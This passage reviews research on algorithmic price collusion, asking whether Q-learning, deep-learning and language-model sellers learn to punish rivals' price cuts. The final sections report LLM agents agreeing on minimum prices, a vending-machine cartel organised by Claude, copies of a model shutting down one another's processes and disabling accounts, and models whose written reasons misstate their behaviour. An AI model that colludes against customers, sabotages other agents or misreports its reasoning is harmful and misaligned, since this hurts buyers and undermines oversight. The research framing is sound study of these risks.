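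Whether the arrangement is free of threats depends on what counts as a threat. The learner has no rule for punishing its rival, but it responds to the rival's behavior. If the second seller permanently charged low prices, the learner's best response would be to lower its own price too, and the second seller would lose its high profits. High prices are profitable for the second seller only because the learner adapts this way. Under Harrington's definition, which is based on how each seller's price responds to the other's, this could still qualify as a reward-punishment scheme.

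A forced-deviation test would probably give a different result, however, because many no-regret algorithms base their prices on the rival's average behaviour over all past rounds. A one-period cut would barely change those prices, and only a long series of cuts would bring them down.

The result also depends on the two sellers using different methods. When both use common no-regret algorithms that rely on past averages, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices converge to the competitive level.

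Even then, firms may be able to delay the fall in prices. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models firms that choose how fast their algorithms learn and take into account the profits they earn before prices settle. If a price cut by one firm gives the other a reason to cut too, a very fast algorithm speeds up the rival's cuts and destroys both firms' margins. The firms therefore choose slow algorithms, even though prices will eventually reach the competitive level.

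### Two causes in one simulated market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found punishment under some conditions and a learning error under others in a simulated financial market. Two Q-learning traders know what an asset will be worth at the end of each period and choose how much to buy or sell. Large orders move the price towards that value and reduce both traders' margins, so trading cautiously is equivalent to charging a high price.

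The outcome depends on noise, which is the typical size of random orders from other people, and on how many investors ignore news and simply buy more when the price is low. When there are many such investors, the market price mostly reflects the balance of orders. If noise is also low, last period's price shows whether someone traded aggressively.

| Noise | Investors who ignore news | What keeps trading cautious | Response to one trader's forced aggressive order |
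|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.1) | Many (500) | Price-trigger punishment | Both trade aggressively next period and lose profit |
| High (100) | Many (500) | Learning bias | None |
| Low or high | Few (5) | Learning bias | None |

In the first market, the profit gain averaged about 0.75, although this was only about 10 percent more profit than under competition. Dou and colleagues also disturbed the price with an unexpected random order. The traders did not react when the order was 0.25 percent of a trader's usual order. When it was between 2.5 and 15 percent, they traded aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount whatever the order's size, and less aggressively in the period after that. This resembles the price wars in Green and Porter's model.

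The learning bias arises because the traders correct entries that are too high but not entries that are too low. Suppose a trader places a large buy order while random buyers push the price up. The trader loses heavily, its entry for large orders drops, and it stops placing them, so the entry stays too low. If random sellers push the price down instead, the trader makes a large profit and its entry becomes too high. It then keeps placing large orders until ordinary results bring the entry back down. The lasting errors mostly affect large orders, which are the most exposed to noise.

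This happened even though the agents explored more than in the 2020 pricing experiment. They would visit each table entry roughly 400 times on average through random choices alone, compared with about 20 times in that experiment.

Whether punishment or the learning bias is at work cannot be identified from profits alone. With many investors who ignore news, each trader earned about 54 per period whether noise was low or high. But more noise lowers the profit gain under punishment, because prices become harder to read, and raises it under the learning bias. Traders' patience also matters for punishment but has little effect on the bias.

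The most direct test hid last period's price from the traders in the low-noise market. The punishment disappeared and the profit gain fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the traders' high profits depended on reacting to past prices, although the change also made learning easier by shrinking each table from 46,500 entries to 1,500.

Dou and colleagues found that no small change of strategy was profitable, but they acknowledge that the outcome is not subgame perfect. Their finding is weaker evidence that the punishment would deter a trader that plans ahead. In the pricing simulation, the deviations that were profitable against the Q-learning sellers ran over several periods.

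## Do the findings hold for other algorithms, other markets and shorter training?

Nearly all the evidence for learned punishment comes from experiments in which two identical Q-learning sellers train for more than a million periods in an unchanging market. Researchers have since relaxed each of these conditions. Prices stay high under most of these changes, but it is often unclear whether the sellers still learn to punish, because researchers measured only prices or profits in many of the experiments.

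### More sellers, unequal costs and changing demand

Calvano and colleagues changed one feature of the standard simulation at a time. The table shows the profit gain for each change and what their main article reports about punishment.

| Change to the market | Profit gain | Punishment of a forced price cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | Makes the cut unprofitable in about 95% of cases |
| Three sellers | 64% | Longer and generally harsher |
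| Four sellers | 56% | Longer and generally harsher |
| Seller 2's unit cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 71% | No figure |
| Demand varies at random, moderately | 80% | No figure |
| Demand varies at random, strongly | 70% | No figure |
| Products become identical | Above 77% | No figure |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% | Mild; the cut pays in a sizable share of cases |

Profit gains fall with more sellers partly because each seller gets less practice with each entry in its table. The table grows from 3,375 entries with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore more and lowered their learning rate, the profit gain rose to about 75 percent. People also seem to find it harder to collude in larger groups. In early laboratory markets, tacit collusion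 was rare among three sellers and almost unknown among four, although some later experiments found groups of people that did about as well as the programs.

Unequal costs reduce joint profit because of how the sellers divide the market. With a unit cost of 0.25, seller 2 would make 72 percent of the two firms' sales under competition. Maximising joint profit would require it to sell even more and seller 1 to sell less, but the programs settled on prices that favoured seller 1, the less efficient seller. Relative to what each would earn under competition, seller 1 did 44 percent better than seller 2. Calvano and colleagues infer that the sellers coordinate about as easily as before, but on an outcome that yields less than the maximum joint profit.

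Entry and exit weakened punishment the most. The newcomer stayed for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 periods, then left for about as long. Both sellers played best responses on the path of play in fewer than 10 percent of sessions, compared with about half in the standard simulation. Much of the remaining profit gain therefore cannot come from deterrence. If sellers set one price per hour, 10,000 periods are about 14 months, so many real markets could change at least this often.

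In the experiments with random demand, each seller saw exactly what its rival had charged. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues made the problem harder by adapting Green and Porter's model, in which a low market price may come from a rival's cheating or from weak demand. Given enough time, Q-learning sellers learned to start price wars when they observed low prices. Both deviations and bad demand shocks set off these wars, which were harsh at first and then faded.

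Green and Porter's theory predicts these price wars. But sellers that respond to any unusual price with low prices would produce the same pattern, so the price wars count as deterrence only if they make cheating unprofitable.

Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, studied sellers that can see the state of demand before they set a price. The paper found that patient sellers charged the same supracompetitive price whether demand was high or low, while impatient ones cut their prices when demand was high. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) gave a reason for such cuts. Undercutting gains the most when demand is high, so sellers that give little weight to future losses can sustain only a lower price then. Sellers that had failed to learn would have no obvious reason to follow this pattern.

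In theory, the findings should hold less well in markets that close on a known date, such as the sale of seats on a particular flight. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last period, so both sellers should compete then. Neither seller then has anything to lose by cutting its price one period earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every period before that. A Q-learning seller can learn this only if its table records how much time is left. With 20 selling periods, the standard table would grow to 67,500 entries. A seller with too little training to fill them might keep its price high to the end without any credible threat of punishment.

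### Sellers that take turns

Competing programs are unlikely to change their prices at the same moment. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) had two Q-learning sellers take turns setting prices, with each price fixed until that seller's next turn. The products are identical and cost nothing to make, and all customers buy from the cheaper seller. Sellers choose from seven prices between 0 and 1, and when both charge the monopoly price of 0.5, each earns 0.125 per period. A seller responds only to its rival's current price, so its Q-table has just 49 entries.

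Undercutting raises profit far more here than in the standard simulation, where the best one-period price cut gains about 10 percent. Here, cutting the price from 0.50 to 0.33 raises a seller's profit by 78 percent, from 0.125 to 0.222, until the rival responds.

Even so, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in what Klein calls a collusive equilibrium, where profits were above the competitive benchmark and neither seller could gain by changing its strategy. In 241 of those runs, both sellers charged the monopoly price. When Klein forced a price cut in these runs, prices spiralled downwards and the deviating seller lost money overall. The average price across runs then rose gradually, but only because individual runs jumped straight back to the monopoly price at different times.

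Klein's simulations probably provide the strongest evidence of deterrence. Klein checked each strategy against the exact best response to the rival, a test that only one of the 1,024 pairs in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* passed. The size of Klein's table may explain much of the difference, since a seller can try each of its 49 entries many times. Patience also mattered, as Klein's sellers consistently learned to compete when the discount factor was low.

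The threats are still not fully credible. In this game, subgame-perfect punishment requires sellers to randomise between staying at a low price and returning to a high one. A trained Q-learning seller cannot randomise, because it always charges the highest-ranked price in its table.

Real sellers rarely take strict turns setting prices. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) studied sellers that update their prices at different times. When the sellers respond to their rivals' past prices, the effect on collusion depends on what information they have.

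### When one seller remembers more than the other

Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, reanalysed Siegieda and Zawisza's simulations of sellers with unequal memory in Klein's market. One seller always responds to its rival's last price. The other does the same, responds to nothing, or responds to both its rival's last price and its own. The table shows where 1,000 runs of each kind ended.

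| Outcome | Equal memory | One seller has no memory | One seller has extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 0.17 | none | 74.2% | none |
| Both charge 0.33 | 42.0% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| Both charge 0.50 (monopoly price) | 25.2% | 8.4% | 51.2% |
| Both charge 0.67 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Prices cycle | 29.5% | none | 5.0% |

Siegieda concludes that unequal memory stabilises collusion. Consistent with this, giving one seller extra memory doubles the share of runs at the monopoly price. However, the average price rises only from about 0.42 to 0.44, because the cycles that disappear also had high average prices. In the few cycles that remain, the seller with extra memory earns 0.132 per period and its rival only 0.059.

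The conclusion fits the case of a seller without memory much less well. Unequal memory eliminates the cycles, but the average price falls to about 0.23. Siegieda's text ranks prices here above those under equal memory, which contradicts the run counts. A price of 0.17 is also competitive in the ordinary sense, because a seller that raised its price alone would lose all its customers, and one that lowered it would have to give the product away.

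The remaining quarter of these runs ended at higher prices without mutual deterrence. Once learning stops, a seller with no memory charges the same price whatever its rival does. If both charge 0.50, the rival could cut its price to 0.33 and earn 0.222 in every period instead of 0.125. Siegieda did not run a forced-deviation test, but here the rules of the market are enough to show that the rival faces no threat of punishment.

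### More prices to choose from

When Klein increased the number of prices from 7 to 25, profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but equilibria became very rare. Prices moved in cycles instead, with the sellers undercutting each other in small steps until one jumped back to a high price and the decline began again.

The same seller always raised the price first. This is costly, because the rival keeps all the customers until it has undercut the new price. The rival was playing a best response and earned as much as a seller in a perfect cartel, or more. The seller that raised the price earned less and could have done better with a different strategy. Customers paid high prices on average, but the sellers were not holding each other to a fixed price by threatening to retaliate.

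Finer price grids also weaken the result when sellers set prices simultaneously, though the size of the effect varies across experiments. The audit's price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200, but Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70 percent with 100 prices. The difference in measures doesn't fully explain this gap, because a price index of 0.23 corresponds to a profit gain of only about 36 percent.

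Neither experiment separates the effect of more prices from that of less practice. With 100 prices, a table has a million entries. At the original exploration settings, purely random play would reach each entry 0.08 times on average, compared with about 20 times when there are 15 prices. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that their sellers would have needed more exploration to learn equally well. They did run each session until the sellers' choices stopped changing, whereas the audit stopped after two million periods, which may explain part of the difference.

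Insufficient training is a less convincing explanation for Klein's cycles, because a Q-table for 25 prices has only 625 entries in that market, fewer than a fifth of the number in the standard simulation.

### Neural networks in place of tables

A table stores a separate estimate for each price, so experience with a price of 1.50 doesn't improve the estimate for 1.51. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates values for all prices at once. In 2021, Hettich applied this method to Q-learning in the same market as the 2020 experiment. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports that learning became faster but still took too long to be commercially plausible.

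Frick used soft actor-critic, a newer method that lets sellers charge any price in a range. Each seller has two networks. The critic estimates how profitable a price is, given the last pair of prices. The actor turns that pair into an average price and a spread, and the seller draws its actual price from the resulting bell curve. After every period, both networks learn from a random batch of 128 stored experiences. The training objective also rewards some randomness, so a seller explores more where no price is clearly best.

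The sellers trained for 50,000 periods, about a thirtieth of the usual time for Q-learning. Frick ran 100 simulations and then forced each seller in turn to make the most profitable one-period price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of these tests.

An unprofitable price cut is a sign of deterrence only when prices are high, because undercutting near the competitive price gains almost nothing even if the rival never retaliates. After only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41 percent of the cuts were already unprofitable. The share of unprofitable cuts is therefore not the share of runs that ended in collusion.

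Prices were not very high on average. The mean profit gain was about 30 percent, less than the 40 percent that two sellers would have if they priced entirely at random. Individual runs ranged from 10 to 60 percent.

In the runs that passed the test, the rival cut its price for one period, and then the sellers matched each other's prices and raised them back together in small steps. The response varied less between runs than it does among Q-learning sellers. In a run that Frick mapped in detail, the sellers returned to the high price after small cuts but settled near the competitive price after a large one. Most Q-learning pairs, by contrast, return to the same prices from any starting point.

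In the other 64 percent of tests, the price cut was profitable. About a fifth of the runs with profitable cuts still showed some retaliation, but it was too weak to deter the cuts, and longer training did not strengthen it. The rest had either erratic prices or high prices that did not depend on what the rival had done.

Frick points out that the profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent, but gains this small reflect how low the prices were more than how well the rival punished. The calculation also spreads the gain from one period over 100 periods. At a profit gain of 30 percent, both sellers charge about 1.56, and the best one-period cut, to about 1.51, raises that period's profit by only 1 percent. Over 100 periods, this comes to 0.01 percent even with no retaliation. The median gain across Frick's tests was 0.003 percent, and a quarter of the gains exceeded 0.017 percent.

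A longer test gives somewhat better support to the runs that passed the one-period test. When Frick repeated the price cut for five periods, 83 percent of the cuts that had been unprofitable remained so. But Frick did not calculate the best possible response to each rival, which is the test that revealed large profitable deviations among Q-learning sellers.

The reason profits were so much lower than with Q-learning is uncertain. Frick notes that each update to the network changes the estimates for every price, which brings the method closer to the synchronous learning that made prices competitive in Asker and colleagues' experiments. The sellers also store up to 100,000 past experiences, so after 50,000 periods they are still learning from periods when their rival priced almost at random.

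Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, another deep learning method, which learns only from a seller's recent behaviour. It kept prices much higher without any punishment, reaching profit gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 periods. The sellers charged high prices whatever their rival did, so a competitor could have undercut them in every period without provoking a response.

### How long would learning take?

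A pricing period has to last long enough for customers to respond to a new price and for the seller to see the resulting profit. If that takes an hour, a year contains 8,760 periods.

| Learning method | Periods | Time at one period per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, standard simulation | 1,500,000 | 171 years |
| Q-learning, sellers take turns | 500,000 | 57 years |
| Soft actor-critic, four sellers | 100,000 | 11 years |
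| Soft actor-critic, two sellers | 50,000 | 6 years |
| Proximal policy optimisation | 5,000 | 7 months |

Only the last of these times would fit comfortably within the life of a typical product, and those sellers had not learned to punish. The figure for four soft actor-critic sellers is the time until punishment made a substantial share of price cuts unprofitable. Financial markets may be an exception, because traders can interact millions of times within days or even hours.

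Shorter periods would speed up learning, but they make the standard discount factor harder to justify. A discount factor of 0.95 per hour means that a dollar of profit tomorrow is worth 29 cents today. A firm that faces an interest rate of 5 percent a year should use about 0.999994 per hour. Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning breaks down at values that close to one, and so did Klein. A firm could still train its software with a discount factor of 0.95, since a punishment that deters an impatient seller from a one-period price cut will usually deter a patient one too. Frick's method avoids the problem by maximising average profit, which requires no discount factor.

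The more practical solution is to train the software in a simulation before using it, since a full session of the 2020 experiment takes only a few seconds of computer time. Programs that beat human champions at board games learn this way. But a high price is profitable only if the rival has learned to keep its price high too, while a strong chess move works against almost any opponent.

A firm that trains its seller against a simulated rival therefore faces the same problem seen in rematching. If the seller sets one price per hour, profits would take years to recover even with learning switched back on. The simulated market may also differ from the real one in its costs or demand.

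Training in advance would work much better if two agents trained together ended up in the same market, for example because competing firms bought their software from one supplier. None of the rematching experiments rules this out. If firms develop their software separately, the evidence so far gives little reason to expect a working punishment scheme from the first day.

### Smarter rivals

A firm can also choose a different algorithm from its competitor's. Frick, following den Boer and colleagues, describes this choice as a separate game played before any prices are set. Each firm picks its algorithm according to how much it expects to earn against the other's. Two Q-learning sellers may earn high profits together, but they would not both keep using Q-learning if one could earn more by switching to another algorithm.

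Some evidence suggests that firms would want to switch away from Q-learning. Siegieda reports that den Boer and colleagues showed that simpler programs, which learn the best price without responding to a rival's past prices, can exploit Q-learning sellers and make the market more competitive. Siegieda also cites 2024 work by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, and by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, in which other algorithms often earned more than Q-learning sellers and pushed prices down. If Q-learning sellers had learned a punishment that worked against every opponent, exploiting them would have been unprofitable.

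The conclusion depends on how quickly the exploited seller can adapt. Frick reports that adopting a learning algorithm can still be an equilibrium choice in den Boer and colleagues' analysis if firms are patient or the algorithms learn fast enough.

The results also depend on what the sellers try to maximise. In *Algorithmic pricing with independent learners and relative experience replay*, Han (2021) trained sellers that compare their profit with their rivals'. Those that were averse to falling behind converged to the competitive price. This may be because a seller that cares mainly about its relative position loses nothing in a price war, so the threat of one does not deter it from undercutting. In the two-price table, an undercutter earns 0.3679 while its rival earns 0.1180, and both earn 0.2229 in the price war that follows.

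### Human rivals

In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner let people compete in a simple market against Q-learning programs that had been trained beforehand and were no longer learning. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is at most 4. Sellers choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5 and have no costs. The competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. After each round, the game continues with 95 percent probability, which gives players the same reason to care about the future as a discount factor of 0.95.

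In markets with two sellers, prices were higher when both sellers were programs than when either was human. Replacing one of two people with a program made little difference. In markets with three sellers, replacing one person with a program made the market more competitive. Prices rose as programs replaced more of the people, and could exceed those in all-human markets, especially when the people were inexperienced.

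The payoffs show why a third seller makes collusion harder to enforce. Two sellers that both charge 4 earn 120 each. If one undercuts to 3, it earns 180, a gain of 60. If both then charge 1 for a single round, the undercutter loses 90, or 85.5 after discounting, so one round of retaliation is enough to deter undercutting.

When three sellers charge 4, each earns only 80, so one that undercuts to 3 gains 100. A round at the competitive price then costs the undercutter 60, or 57 after discounting, so retaliation has to last at least two rounds to make the cut unprofitable. This fits the longer punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed with three and four sellers.

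A person who faces a trained program also has to work out what it is doing, and the program learned its responses while competing with other programs. Werner contrasts this with an experiment by Normann and Sternberg, who put a tit-for-tat program in a market with two people. Prices were higher there than in markets with three people, whether or not the participants knew that one seller was a computer. The two experiments differ in several ways, but a simple rule that people can recognise after a few rounds may keep prices higher than a rule that a program learned alongside another learning program.

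## Do sellers run by language models retaliate?

A Q-learning seller starts with no information about markets, but a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, has already been trained on a vast amount of text, some of it about competition and price wars. A firm can have one set prices by describing the job in plain language. Each period, the model receives its instructions and a record of recent prices and profits, then replies with a price. It doesn't need long training in the market, and it can give reasons for its price. If it can send messages, it can also threaten a rival openly.

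A Q-learning seller can learn to retaliate only from its own profits, but a language model might retaliate because of a hint in its instructions, because the idea is common in its training text, or because it copies the last price it was shown. It might also write about retaliation without ever carrying it out.

### Small changes of wording

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in the standard market. Each run lasted 300 periods, which would be less than two weeks at one price per hour. The sellers saw their unit cost, the last 100 periods of prices, and their own sales and profits. They did not see the demand formula and were not told that the rival was a program. Because a language model keeps no memory between replies, each seller also wrote down plans and insights, which it received back in the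 next period.

Both versions of the instructions made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned collusion or retaliation. P1 also told the seller not to take actions that undermine profitability. P2 encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and stated that pricing below the competitor usually increases the quantity sold.

Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Sellers with P2 charged an average of 1.69 over the last 50 periods, with a profit gain of about 55 percent. Sellers with P1 charged more, sometimes more than the monopoly price, and their joint profit came close to the maximum. When asked, these sellers could already state that a lower price usually sells more, so the difference in pricing came from emphasis rather than information. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated P1 with the newer GPT-5.2. The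 average price was 1.79 and the average profit gain was about 43 percent.

In a third version, Fish and colleagues tried to make the sellers less patient by telling them that sooner profit is always preferable. The average price was 1.685, almost the same as under P2. This is a weak test of whether threats matter, because the instruction gave no discount rate and even a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 prefers profit sooner.

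*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested patience more directly. Pairs of patient sellers run by GPT-5-mini kept prices above the competitive level, but the effect was weaker when the two sellers differed. The paper also tested a plain instruction to avoid tacit collusion, and describes sensitivity to such wording as a difference from Q-learning.

### What GPT-4 wrote about price wars

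Fish and colleagues did not force a price cut. They inferred retaliation from the sellers' text and from the prices they happened to charge.

The plans contained 88,419 sentences, and 239 of them mentioned a price war. Nearly all of those (221) were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60 percent of the 221 came from sellers with P1. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an early period, replaced a seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and let it choose a price. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9 percent of the difference between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered prices by 0.038. Erasing the insights cannot explain both changes, because prices moved in opposite directions.

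This is good evidence that GPT-4's written plans influence its prices, but weaker evidence that fear of a price war kept prices high in the original runs. Only one sentence in 370 mentioned price wars, and the resets covered periods 2 to 13, when many sellers were still experimenting. The test also concerns what a seller expects its rival to do, and the rival might not retaliate.

To test whether sellers actually retaliate, Fish and colleagues measured how closely each seller's price followed the rival's previous price. With P1, when the rival's price was 0.10 lower, the seller's price was about 0.01 lower in the next period, and about half of any change carried over to the period after that. The response was weaker with P2. They consider this pattern consistent with a reward-punishment scheme.

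A response that small would do little to deter price cuts. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one cuts its price by 10 percent for a single period. That seller gains about 0.037 under the demand formula. If its rival reacts as estimated, the seller loses only about 0.019 over all later periods, so the cut is profitable. But the estimate averages over ordinary price movements, and GPT-4 might respond more harshly to a large, sudden cut.

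### Forcing a language model to cut its price

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran the forced-deviation test on language models. They copied a market mid-run, made one seller in the copy cut its price by 10 percent for one period, and compared the rival's next prices in the copy and the original. Both versions used the same random draws, so that any difference would come from the price cut.

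A seller that lowers its price after a rival's cut isn't necessarily punishing the rival, because the most profitable response is usually to lower its own price somewhat. In this market, a seller that maximizes only current profit lowers its price by roughly 40 percent of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu counted a response as punishment only if it was clearly larger than that.

Of nine models instructed to set prices, only GPT-5.2 met this standard. It matched the whole cut in the next period and kept its price down by at least half that amount afterwards. When instructed to consider only the current period's profit, it matched 45 percent of the cut for one period and almost none of it later. The full response therefore depended on giving weight to future profit, as a punishment should. In some of its plans, GPT-5.2 wrote explicitly that it should match a competitor's cut immediately but not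 undercut it.

A seller can deter a rival's price cut just by matching it. In one session, the sellers had settled on a price of 1.81. A seller that cuts to 1.63 for one period gains about 0.039. If its rival matches the cut in the next period, the first seller loses about 0.098 in that period if it has returned to 1.81, or about 0.045 if it has stayed at 1.63. Even the smaller loss slightly outweighs the gain.

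But GPT-5.2 rarely had a high price to defend, since only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. Average profit was not reliably above the competitive level. The effect of a price cut on the deviating seller's profit varied too much across the eight sessions to show that the cut reduced it. Tran and Yu also did not test the strongest models from other companies, so the count of one in nine is weak evidence about those models.

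The other eight models sometimes charged high prices too, and another test suggests why. Tran and Yu multiplied all costs and product values by ten, as if the market had switched to a smaller currency unit. If sellers are in equilibrium, with or without threats, their prices should rise tenfold and the price index should stay the same. The index changed in six of seven cases, falling from 0.96 to 0.25 for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and from 0.85 to slightly below zero for Microsoft's Phi-4. These sellers seem to have chosen numbers that looked like reasonable prices, regardless of what the rival might do.

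The same experiments weaken the statistical evidence that GPT-4 punishes rivals. Tran and Yu told another model, gpt-oss-20b, to pursue only current profit, which gave it no reason to punish. Its prices followed the rival's previous price about twice as closely as GPT-4's had.

### Training a language model against different rivals

Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices. The method runs a group of sessions side by side and makes a choice more likely if the profits that follow it are above the group's average. The table shows what the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, did against a copy of itself after training with each kind of rival.

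| Rival during training | Price against a copy | Response to a forced 10% cut | Effect on the deviating seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | About 1.50 | None | No clear gain or loss |
| One that copies the model's last price | About 2.00 | None | Gains |
| One that often undercuts | About 2.00 in most runs | Matches the cut | Loses in 4 of 9 training runs |

The second and third sellers charge the same price and earn almost the same profit, about 50 percent more than under competition. Only a forced price cut reveals that the third seller punishes undercutting. The second learned not to undercut a rival that would retaliate, but it was never undercut during training, so it never learned to respond.

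The third model learned to match price cuts because matching won back customers in the next period. Its training rival returned to the monopoly price whether or not the model responded, so matching did not discourage the rival from cutting. But when two copies of the model compete, matching can make undercutting unprofitable. The deterrent is weak, since cuts of up to 5 percent are still profitable. A price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price, so both sellers earn more when both lower their prices slightly.

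A harsher response would have earned the model more, because Tran and Yu had programmed the rival to stop undercutting for ten periods if the model answered with a price well below the competitive level. The model tried such a price only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 answers in each training run, and never learned to use one. When Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the model's answers with a price war, the model learned to start price wars in every run, but mostly in situations like those where they had forced one.

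Q-learning sellers, which try every price, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs after 30 times as much experience. A language model mostly tries prices that already seem sensible, so it learns faster but can miss a costly punishment.

### Who gains when the models differ?

Competing firms may well use different models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested eleven combinations of models in a market with four sellers, running each combination 20 times for 200 periods. The models were the cheapest current ones from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

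| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 35% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −4% |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −11% |
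| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

Together, the GPT sellers had a low profit gain because most of their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, not because the sellers competed.

Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which these two models almost stopped changing them. Lee concludes that Gemini's high starting price raised the prices at which its markets settled. The evidence for each mixture of models is weak. After Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, only the low profit in the market with one of each model was statistically significant, and only in one of two tests.

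In the markets with two models, the sellers that kept prices high earned less than those that priced just below them. Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79, a difference that cost each Gemini seller 28 percent of the gap between monopoly and competitive profit. DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order in the market with one seller of each model, but in the figures for that market Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. The firm whose model raises prices may therefore not be the one that profits, which matters for deciding who is liable.

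*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which one seller's high price lets another profit by charging less. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that a larger model can act as the leader and a smaller one as the follower.

An effective threat of punishment should make it unprofitable to stay below the leader in this way. Lee recorded what sellers did when a rival newly undercut them by at least one cent, but did not force any price cuts. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude lowered their prices in the period after an undercut about half the time. Later they did so 22 and 18 percent of the time, respectively. These two models had the highest profits in their own markets and were the least likely to respond once prices had settled. This is evidence against punishment, but weaker than a forced cut would give, because a seller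 might ignore a one-cent undercut and still retaliate against a large one.

### Sellers that can talk to each other

In all the pricing experiments so far, sellers could communicate only through prices. Messages let sellers form an ordinary cartel and say what will happen to anyone who breaks the agreement.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, treats collusion as one of three basic ways groups of AI agents can go wrong. In collusion, agents cooperate successfully at someone else's expense. The other two are miscoordination, where agents with compatible goals fail to work together, and conflict, where agents with different goals harm one another.

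Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments that produced both collusion and conflict. In a pricing game, three to eight agents each had a wholesale cost of 10 and were told to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When they had no direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

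Anthropic did not force any agent to cut its price, so the experiment does not show what would have happened to an agent that broke the agreement. It also published no price or profit figures for this game. The messages clearly show an agreement, but the fact that prices matched to the penny is harder to interpret, since identical sellers would also charge identical prices under competition. In a separate prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

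The sabotage in Anthropic's experiments came from a different task. Three copies of a model were told to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. Over four hours, they came to treat one another as saboteurs, shutting down one another's processes and disabling accounts. Anthropic ran 120 such episodes for each model. The conflict ended in a truce in 98 percent of episodes with Claude Mythos 5, while in most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 it ended by force or did not end. These agents retaliated, but they did so to finish a task, so the result is weak evidence of whether they would sacrifice profit to punish a price cut.

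Andon Labs, an AI company, runs a simulation in which models operate competing vending machines at the same location. The news report *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* says that Claude organised a price-fixing cartel, the price of bottled water rose to $3, and Claude declared its coordination a success. Fish and colleagues point out that the models in this test had ways to communicate other than through prices, and used them to collude. The evidence of collusion is again the agents' own messages. The news report does not mention a forced price cut or a measured response to one.

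### Are stated reasons evidence of motive?

A seller's written reason explains its price only if the seller would have charged a different price without it. When Fish and colleagues replaced GPT-4's plans, its prices changed in the direction the new plans suggested, so the text had some effect on that model's prices. Other experiments show that what a model writes can be a poor predictor of what it does.

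GPT-5.2 retaliated, and it mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its replies to Tran and Yu. Some open models mentioned them in up to 16 percent of replies but did not retaliate. When Tran and Yu let a language model send one message per period in a simulated financial market, most of its messages proposed acting together. None of the messages contained a threat, and when one trader was made to deviate, the others did not respond.

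Among Lee's sellers, DeepSeek wrote about price wars in 53 percent of periods and Claude in 4 percent, but the markets run by Claude were far more profitable. By contrast, when Fish and colleagues compared two prompts for GPT-4, more frequent talk of price wars went with higher prices.

The text that sellers write can also be wrong about their own interest. In four of the runs with four Gemini sellers, prices stayed at 3.00, and the sellers described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that none of them had a reason to leave. Each was earning about 0.034 per period. By the demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 0.54, sixteen times as much, until the others reacted. If all four had charged the competitive price, each would have earned 0.08, so the threat of ordinary competition could not have kept them at 3.00.

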